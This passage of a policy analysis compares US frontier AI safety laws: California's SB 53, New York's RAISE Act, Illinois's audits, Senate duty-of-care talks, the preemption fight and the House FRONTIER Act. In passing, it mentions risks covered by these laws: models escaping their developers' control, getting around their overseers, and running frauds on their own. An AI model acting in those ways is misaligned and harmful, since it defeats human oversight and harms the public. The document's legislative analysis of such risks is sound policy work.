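The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case in November 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 53. Its paper, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, calls the law "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework." It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

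### The gaps in SB 53

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the main criticisms, a large frontier developer promises in its safety framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until its safeguards stop 99 percent of test attempts to extract weapons instructions. It then finishes a new model whose safeguards stop only 90 percent.

The developer chose the 99 percent figure itself, and SB 53 would have allowed it to choose 90 or 50. ARI argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. That may go slightly too far, since a court might doubt that such a document describes an "approach" to each of the ten required topics. But a weak policy that honestly covered all ten would probably comply. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" would make the description fuller without making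 the policy stronger.

The developer can also lower the target to 90 percent before the release. It would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the public might learn of it only after the model is available. The ban on false statements would apply to those reasons. A company could therefore lower its target to keep up with a competitor, but it could not lawfully claim that new safety research had prompted the change.

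ARI adds that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use. The statute imposes no such duty directly, but it does require a company to follow its own framework. A developer that has promised to act on such a discovery must therefore do so until it amends the promise. This requirement does little to constrain companies with weak frameworks.

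If the developer instead releases the model at 90 percent without changing the framework, it breaks the law, but the state has to find out before it can act. ARI expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and therefore to reach only fairly egregious cases. The public has little information because, as the news outlet CalMatters points out, California keeps companies' incident reports confidential and will anonymize the yearly summaries it starts publishing in 2027. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the experts' report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

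The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that can be fined. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

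Two more of ARI's complaints apply mainly to a federal copy of the state laws. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise SB 53 when the technology changes, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree on the need. ARI therefore wants to give a federal agency the authority to change which models and companies the law covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report. It also wants to give federal experts legal powers to respond when a catastrophe is under way or imminent. SB 53 requires a developer to report an imminent threat of death or injury within 24 hours, but it does not give any official the power to order the developer to address the threat.

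ARI's paper presents New York's RAISE Act as the better model, partly because the Act banned unreasonably risky releases, but the March 2026 amendment later removed that ban. Critics of SB 53 can no longer point to a state law in force, or about to take effect, that contains the kind of standard they want.

### What the critics would add

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and for mandatory independent audits. They wrote that transparency will keep falling short unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed as an individual.

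The letter also asks Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. This is consistent with thinking the state laws are inadequate, because the signatories would keep them alongside federal law but don't think they are strong enough to be the entire federal standard.

People who hold this view usually want some combination of four measures. A duty of care would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm, whatever their frameworks promised. Outside audits would check their work. An agency would have power to order corrections or block a release. Government testers would examine the most capable models before the public could use them. Each measure would treat the developer with the 90 percent safeguards differently:

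| Rule | Result if the developer lowers its target to 90 percent and plans to release |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | It may release, if it publishes the revised framework and an honest justification on time |
| Illinois's audit | The auditor checks compliance with the framework but has no duty to judge whether 90 percent is enough |
| Audit of adequacy | The auditor can report that 90 percent is too low |
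| Duty of care | The developer must be able to show that releasing at 90 percent was reasonable |
| Government testing | Officials can measure the safeguards themselves before release |
| Power to block | The government can stop the release if it judges the model unsafe |

Audits and testing produce information, but legislators would still have to specify what follows from a bad result. The consequences of breaching a duty of care may come only after the release, when a regulator or court decides that the company did too little. Only the power to block a release reliably prevents it, which is why that power is the most contentious of these measures.

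The measures also depend on disclosure more than is apparent from the argument between the two camps. A court deciding what was reasonable will want to know what other developers do, and their published frameworks would be good evidence. ARI itself suggests that federal standards could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. The two camps disagree about whether Congress should enact disclosure alone and wait.

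### The Senate proposals of September 2026

Two Senate proposals in September 2026 went well beyond disclosure. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the first. It would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to the Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block the release of models it deemed unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

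Rozen's follow-up three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, described how officials would enforce the duty. Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would have to justify its precautions when asked, whereas SB 53 requires the attorney general to show that a company broke its own framework.

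Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable," and most of the draft's practical effect depends on that word. The leading companies might already comply if it meant following common industry practice, but the duty could work much like a licensing system if it meant reducing risk to a level the commerce secretary found acceptable. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text by September 14. The reported terms come largely from unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist, so they are better evidence of what senators were willing to discuss than of what a bill would have said.

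The draft may also have covered fewer risks than the state laws. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," but the state definition also covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test for dangerous cyber capabilities as well as weapons risks. After the talks stalled, she kept government testing in a framework that Roll Call described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

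The Democrats' proposal, Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

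Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, shows in more detail how early access could work. Developers would register their frontier models and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model weights and technical details of how the model runs. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Its fines would reach California's maximum for a single violation within ten days.

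The July bill also defines frontier models by what they can do. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) covers any model, or combination of models, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would cover the small distilled models that the states' computing threshold misses, but it is much harder to apply. A developer can count computing operations but may not know what a model could do after someone else modifies it.

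Government testing has had Republican support too. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test every model from developers above a computing threshold before it reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

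### Rigid rules and inexperienced regulators

Supporters of disclosure reply that detailed safety rules soon go out of date. This was Bailey's reason for starting with transparency, and Anthropic had a similar worry about the testing requirements in SB 1047. It is a good argument against writing a 99 percent target into a statute, because developers might learn in a year that its test measured the wrong thing and still have to meet the target.

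The argument is weaker against a duty of care, since what is reasonable can change as safety methods improve. But a general duty gives companies less warning of what they must do. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a general duty and letting an agency issue and revise specific standards, which is roughly what ARI proposes. But the agency might be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its comments on OpenAI's proposal, notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still hasn't settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report.

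This leads to the objection that the government lacks the expertise to judge frontier models. The institute makes a similar point about the CAISI evaluation that OpenAI wants to make mandatory. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release. A 45-day access period would have the same problem. If the testers could not finish in time, the law would have to either allow the model's release without full testing or make the company wait for an understaffed agency.

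The proposals also disagree about which experts to rely on, variously choosing the Commerce Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and the national laboratories. Some of these bodies know a great deal about weapons or cyberattacks, which is probably why senators chose them, but they may not be able to test a new model thoroughly in a few weeks. The objection is stronger against giving an agency an immediate veto over every release than against letting it block particular models on clear evidence, with review by a court. The lack of a statute designed for these decisions does not keep officials from making them, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 when it restricted access to two Anthropic models.

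Private auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. Industry objects that audits put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Illinois partly addresses this objection by letting developers impose security conditions on auditors. To judge adequacy, however, auditors would need a standard, and developers, auditors and officials have not agreed on how safe a frontier model should be.

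### Whether stronger provisions can pass

The most practical reply is that stronger provisions keep failing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and California and New York removed most of the provisions that critics now want. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the duty-of-care talks in Congress had stalled by the end of September. Cruz blocked Warner's bill the same week.

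In the states, governors did more than legislatures to stop the stronger provisions. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and New York's passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which it later removed under its agreement with Governor Hochul. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement. The federal failures are harder to interpret. Cruz's objection stopped Warner's bill without a vote, so its failure doesn't indicate how many senators would have supported it. Congress has not passed a disclosure law either. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September senators were working on one that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. President Trump said that month that existing authorities were adequate, and Rozen took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. If so, a copy of SB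 53 would face the same obstacle as a duty of care.

What is politically feasible has also shifted in both directions. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against AI regulation. By September 2026, the Republican majority leader was discussing a federal power to block releases. Disclosure requirements are probably still easier to pass than any of the stronger measures, but the gap could narrow quickly after a serious incident, which is when Congress would be most likely to use a template.

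### Strengthening the law later

Supporters of disclosure can accept much of the criticism and still argue that Congress should pass the state text first. Disclosure would give Congress evidence about which safety practices work, and Congress could then add stronger duties. Illinois offers some support for this approach, since it enacted California's disclosure rules and added an audit requirement just over nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

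That happened because a second legislature was free to go further than the first. Under a federal floor, states could do this again by adding audits or a duty of care to the national disclosure rules, and Congress could see how those additions worked before adopting them. ARI's point about slow federal updates would matter less, because the public would not depend on Congress alone for updates.

The reply is much weaker if the federal law also bars states from setting stricter rules. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and states could not test alternatives. Companies would probably also have less reason to bargain. Many support a federal law partly because it would end the separate state laws, and once they had that, they would gain little from a stricter federal law. Congress could still amend the law after another disaster, but the disclosure rules would have been the national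 standard until then.

A time limit on the ceiling would help, because its approaching end would give companies a reason to negotiate again. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A three-year block could still prevent a good deal of evidence from being gathered. If Congress copied SB 53 in early 2027 and barred stricter state rules until 2030, it could suspend Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. The House draft reduced this problem by including federal audits of whether companies' precautions were adequate, according to LawAI. ARI welcomed the revised version, the FRONTIER Act, as an improvement but said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that it was not yet good enough.

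Congress could also let an agency strengthen the rules without a new vote. New York's office can already add reporting and publication requirements, but a federal agency would need broader authority to require better safeguards. A duty of care can also become stricter to some extent without a new vote, because a precaution that was reasonable in 2027 might not be in 2029. The Senate negotiators' draft would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on some catastrophic risks, but its central duty could have become stricter while states were barred. SB 53's duties can't adapt in this way. If Congress copied them unchanged and made them a permanent ceiling, developers could improve their frameworks voluntarily, but no state or federal agency could make them do so.

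## Whether a federal law should displace the state laws

The Trump administration, the libertarian Cato Institute and many AI companies want a federal ceiling, meaning that Congress alone would make the rules for frontier models. Supporters of a federal floor, who include state attorneys general, state legislators and many AI safety groups, want states to remain free to go further than Congress does. Some of these supporters would rather have no federal law than a weak one that overrides the states.

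### From the 2025 moratorium to the White House recommendations

Congress first voted on the question in 2025, when the budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Supporters had already softened the moratorium. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts put federal broadband money at risk only for states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million, and tried to exempt laws on "child online safety."

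The 2025 vote count makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz led the Senate push for the moratorium but voted to remove it. The senators were also rejecting a ban on state laws that offered no federal rules in their place. By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a different deal, which would combine a federal duty of care with a bar on some state laws about catastrophic risk. The 2025 vote is a poor guide to how senators would vote on such a deal.

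Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* urged Congress to act, warning that inaction would "open the floodgates" to more confusing and costly state rules, but Congress left preemption out of the bill. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium before President Trump turned to an executive order.

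Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal agencies to act against "onerous" state laws until Congress passes such a standard. A leaked draft had criticized SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The final text dropped both passages and criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, thought these changes made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain."

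The order also asked the president's advisers for a legislative proposal, which the White House released in March 2026 as the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and prevent fraud, and would still decide where data centers go and how state agencies use AI.

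Congress could adopt these recommendations in full without requiring any company to publish a safety framework. National security agencies would only need the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plans to deal with any concerns, and Congress would not create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate development, so both would probably be preempted, and no comparable federal duties would replace them.

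### The case for a federal ceiling

A company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country. It can't easily train a separate version for each state, so a state that regulates training in effect regulates it nationwide. The Cato Institute argues that AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce and therefore "an inherently federal issue." The White House recommendations take the same position on AI development in particular.

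This raises a democratic objection to state laws, because California's legislators can change the product that people in Ohio use even though Ohioans did not elect them. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay that supports a congressional deal, finds it strange that some people are content to let states effectively set federal AI policy. Vice President JD Vance made the argument partisan, saying that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. Democrats control all three states with frontier laws, but the Illinois bill also had support from nearly all Republicans.

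The argument for displacing state laws is much stronger against some rules than others. If New York had kept its ban on unreasonably risky releases, a dispute there could have delayed a model's release across the whole country. But California's requirement that companies post their safety frameworks online puts almost no burden on people in Ohio, who can also read the frameworks.

National security is probably the best reason for a federal ceiling on state rules. Federal agencies have intelligence about foreign weapons programs and hacking groups that a state emergency office lacks. If a new model could attack power grids, officials might have to consult allies, restrict exports and keep the details secret, and fifty states could not sensibly make those decisions separately.

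Bullock (2026), a critic of the June 2026 House draft, accepts much of this argument. He argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that serious regulation of frontier AI will almost certainly have to be federal, because no state has expertise or resources comparable to the federal government's. He gives the example of Illinois, where developers will pay their own auditors. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least troublesome, and Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of lax ones.

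These are good reasons for Congress to act, but they don't show that states must stop regulating. A company can send a safety summary to California while a federal agency tests the same model, and SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. A conflict would be more likely if a state tried to stop the release of a model that federal officials had cleared, but none of the three state laws gives an official that power.

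Supporters of a ceiling also point to cost. According to the executive order, the burden of "50 different regulatory regimes" is heaviest for start-ups. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for Cato, Londono (2026) argues from experience with other digital technologies that a regulatory patchwork is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal framework must therefore preempt state law. An AI incident could make the problem worse, because many state legislatures might respond at once, each with its own definition of a dangerous model. A company could then face a dozen different laws within a year.

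### How much the differences cost

The patchwork of frontier safety laws currently consists of three statutes with mostly the same wording. Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical." The statutes differ mainly in incident deadlines, penalties, audits and state filings.

A large frontier developer could handle many of these differences by following the strictest version of each rule everywhere. For example, it could write its framework to New York's standard and report every incident within 72 hours. It would still have to register in two states and hire an auditor for Illinois.

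The duplicate registrations are the best example of a duty that costs money without making a model noticeably safer. The audit probably costs more, but it has a safety purpose. A company that wants a federal ceiling to avoid the audit is objecting to a stricter rule, and would presumably still object if all fifty states required the same audit.

Neither the executive order nor the White House recommendations estimate the burden in dollars. Even if the extra state filings cost a large frontier developer $5 million a year, a deliberately high guess, that would be less than 1 percent of its revenue. The order's concern about start-ups also has little to do with these laws, which put few duties on companies below the revenue threshold. The concern fits Colorado's original law better, because that law covered businesses that used AI as well as those that built it and required substantial record-keeping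 from both.

The costs could grow because New York's new office can add requirements and three attorneys general could interpret the same words differently. A federal floor would prevent neither and would add a fourth set of duties.

The state laws offer a partial remedy because they accept an equivalent or stricter federal rule for incident reporting. But if Congress copied SB 53's 15-day deadline, the federal rule probably would not count as equivalent in New York or Illinois. A federal 72-hour deadline could let one report serve all four governments without preemption.

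### The case for a federal floor

Three states passed frontier safety laws between September 2025 and July 2026, and Congress passed none. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

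Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that for two decades state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled, and that the House draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling. A ceiling would leave the public dependent on Congress, which has been slower to act than the states.

A bipartisan group of 24 state attorneys general opposed preemption by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). They cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and their role as the first to respond to consumer complaints. That role matters more for scams and harmful chatbots than for frontier safety, because consumers are unlikely to complain to a state office about the information a model can provide about pathogens before something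 goes wrong.

The House draft also alarmed state legislators. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared losing the power to regulate AI and mitigate its worst effects. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, sided with the states by signing ARI's September letter. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored that state's law, told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent." When the White House published its recommendations, Governor Newsom's spokesperson accused Trump of trying to "gut" California laws that protect residents, according to the Daily Herald. However, Newsom's signing message for SB 53 showed that he does not oppose every federal standard.

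Bullock sees a larger problem in displacing laws that states have not written yet. He argues that states meant the three frontier statutes as a foundation, and that as models become more capable, states will pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026. The House draft would block state laws on AI development for those three years. Bullock also fears that Congress would lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" set of rules indefinitely, because federal laws have been much harder to pass than state laws. The draft's three-year limit partly addresses this objection, but three years is a long time in a field where one model announcement in April 2026 changed the policy debate within weeks.

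A ceiling can also override state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Bullock expects that courts would read the House draft as overriding part of a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Supporters of a narrow ceiling for frontier safety may not want that result, and they could lose votes over it.

A weak federal law could be worse than none, depending on what it displaces. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, Illinois would lose its audits, and New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and its power to write new rules. The disclosure duties would apply nationwide, but that is a limited gain because a framework posted for California is already visible in every state. Federal officials would get incident reports directly, which could be valuable in an emergency, but a federal law that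 let states require more would give them the same reports without ending the Illinois audits.

The same text would be more attractive as a ceiling if California's were the only state law, or if courts were about to strike down the others. It would also be more valuable if a federal agency enforced it much more vigorously than state attorneys general do. Critics have reason to doubt that Congress would add much to it under the current president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto by an administration that wants light regulation, and sees this as an opportunity for a light federal law.

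Public opinion seems to favor the states' side, but the evidence is weak. Bullock writes that New York voters overwhelmingly support the RAISE Act, and that federal AI policy is much more popular than stopping states from making their own, but gives no figures for either claim. And voters who support a state safety law might not object if Congress replaced it with an equally strong national one.

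### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order can tell federal officials what to do, but it cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. California companies still had to obey SB 53 after Trump signed his order. To displace SB 53, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that preempts it, or a court ruling that it is unlawful. The law firm Baker Botts likewise writes in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* that creating the task force did not change any company's obligations.

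The Justice Department set up that task force on January 9, 2026, to challenge state AI laws in court. The department was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird thought the task force would probably challenge both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but was less sure who would win.

There is no public sign that the Justice Department has challenged California's or New York's law. In mid-June the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money from a state. That finding omits a case in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's AI law on April 9 and the department intervened on xAI's side later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the intervention as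 apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

The Colorado case would be of little use against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither law imposes duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that Colorado's duties would force companies to discriminate by race, sex or religion, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. Colorado's legislature had repealed the disputed provision by July, according to News From The States.

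A suit against SB 53 would more likely rely on the Commerce Clause. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws affecting interstate trade generally stand unless they deliberately favor businesses inside the state. SB 53 doesn't favor California companies, and several of the developers it regulates are based there.

Challengers could also use the test from an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court used this test against an Arizona rule that required growers to pack cantaloupes in the state, and noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. To win against the RAISE Act, the department would have to persuade a judge that the safety benefits New York's legislature expected were too small to justify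 the burden. Bullock thinks courts would leave that judgment to legislators. He is a critic of broad preemption, but his reading of *Ross* is hard to rebut, at least for laws that only require disclosure.

A First Amendment challenge may be a greater risk to these laws. A company could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework forces it to speak on a disputed subject. The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.

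The order's other measures have moved slowly, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and most have legal problems that Bullock identified when Trump signed the order.

| Measure | Progress | Difficulty in using it against SB 53 or RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Missed its March 11 deadline; still unpublished in late April | A list does not change any company's duties |
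| Loss of broadband funds and other grants | Commerce missed the same deadline for the broadband conditions; no sign of withheld money by mid-June | Congress set the broadband formula and did not make AI laws a condition |
| FCC disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | Its 90-day clock starts only when Commerce publishes the list | The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one |
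| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Proposed in July, after a missed deadline | The frontier laws require disclosures and do not tell companies to change a model's answers |

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the FTC's proposed statement, on which the commission took public comments until July 31. The FCC standard is the measure most clearly aimed at laws like SB 53, but it is also among the least likely to survive in court. Even a supporter of preemption, cited by Bullock, called the attempt futile.

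The order's threat to broadband funding could matter more than lawsuits. It puts at risk the part of the $42.45 billion program that won't go to building networks, which Bullock reports is estimated at more than $21 billion. States would have reasonable arguments if they sued over the money. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. But the broadband statute makes the government's funding decisions unusually hard to challenge, and a state could wait years for its money even if it won.

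That threat is weakest against the states that already have frontier laws. California and New York are rich enough to do without the money, whereas a smaller, rural state might drop a bill to protect its share. Axios also reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills it disliked. So the order may do more to stop new state laws than to remove existing ones, though it did not stop Illinois.

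### Displacing only what Congress replaces

Some critics of the House draft would accept preemption on the right terms. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces the states' disclosure, incident reporting and audit rules for catastrophic risk with strong federal versions. He thinks an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

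The House sponsors say they have done something close to this. A document from Representative Trahan's office says that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, warns that disagreement about what the draft offers could make a deal harder to reach.

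Even if Congress preempted state laws only on the subjects its own law covers, it would have to decide what counts as the same subject. If it required disclosure, incident reporting and audits, and barred state laws on only those three matters, a state could still impose a duty of care or ban unreasonably risky releases. Companies would have little reason to accept that bargain, because they have fought those kinds of state laws hardest. OpenAI, for example, wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks, which would bar states from addressing those risks by any method.

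The national security argument gives companies some support here, because decisions about whether a dangerous model may be released are the ones that most need to be federal. By Steinhauser's test, though, Congress could take those decisions from the states only if it provided a federal safeguard, such as a duty of care or a power to block releases. SB 53 contains neither, so a federal copy of it could fairly replace California's disclosure rules, but not Illinois's audits or a future state limit on dangerous releases.

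## How the state provisions change in the federal bills

House members wrote four federal versions of these rules between June and November 2026. They kept most of the states' disclosure provisions, added enforcement powers that no state has, and proposed three different ways of handling state law.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call, and covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. On July 23, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate 74-page bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives,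 2026).

Two more proposals followed on November 19. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the SAFE AI Act had become a discussion draft by December 4.

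The June and July texts are in statutory language, so a reader can compare them with the state laws clause by clause.

| Provision | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Copied | Copied |
| Test for a large developer | Copied | Changed to AI spending plus revenue, with a third tier |
| Safety framework | Copied with small changes | Copied, with federal minimum requirements added |
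| Transparency report | Copied | Copied, with a delay for confidential releases |
| Agency that receives reports | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, as in California | 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois |
| Registration | Dropped | Copied from New York and Illinois |
| Whistleblower protection | Shortened | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | Same |
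| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, and licensed verifiers for the largest |
| Emergency orders | None | Added |

### Which developers the bills cover

The June draft kept the states' $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers but also exempted any company with annual revenue of $50 million or less. Under that exemption, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could have released a frontier model without publishing even a transparency report.

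The July bill removed that exemption and sorted developers into three tiers. Every company that trains a frontier model must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large frontier developers, which had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months, must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor each year and register. Very large frontier developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization.

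The spending test fixes part of the problem with the states' revenue threshold. A startup that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years escapes the heavier duties in all three states, but would count as large under the July bill. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year but spent only $700 million on AI over three years needs a framework in California, but would not need one under the federal bill. A laboratory with no revenue still escapes the heavier duties under both the state laws and the federal bill, however much it spends.

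The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, although ARI wanted the agency to be able to do both. The agency could exempt companies from the law as computing gets cheaper, but it could not add a developer whose small distilled model turned out to be dangerous.

The definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, was looser in the June draft and moved back toward the state wording in July. The June draft omitted the requirement that all the harm come from a single incident, so losses from many separate frauds that a model ran on its own could have counted together. It also omitted the exclusion for falls in share prices. The July bill restored both limits. It differs from the state laws mainly in adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons and in requiring that a model's help be "not publicly available" instead of "expert-level."

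### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

The federal list of framework topics clearly derives from California's. Under SB 53, a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, while under both federal texts it would describe how it "carries out" each one. The federal wording may be stronger, because a developer in California can explain that it prefers not to use outside assessors, but it is harder to describe how it carries out "utilizing a third party" without using one.

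Both federal lists refer to the developer's review of "such mitigation," but omit California's earlier item requiring a developer to describe its mitigations. The July bill also drops the June draft's separate topic on managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A developer would still have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months unless they agree on another schedule.

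The most important addition requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year. These minimums could answer the complaint that SB 53 lets a company choose its own standard. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the frameworks as "conforming to" them. But the section that requires frameworks and sets the fines does not refer to the minimums, which are in a different section. A company whose framework fell below the minimums could argue that it had not violated the section that carries the fines, though Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

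The July bill gives regulators more information than the state laws do and may give the public less. When a developer redacts a document, it must send the Under Secretary the full version, whereas California only requires the developer to keep it. But the bill also adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction, which the June draft did not do. A safety framework largely describes such mechanisms, so a company that read this ground broadly could remove much of what the law is supposed to make public.

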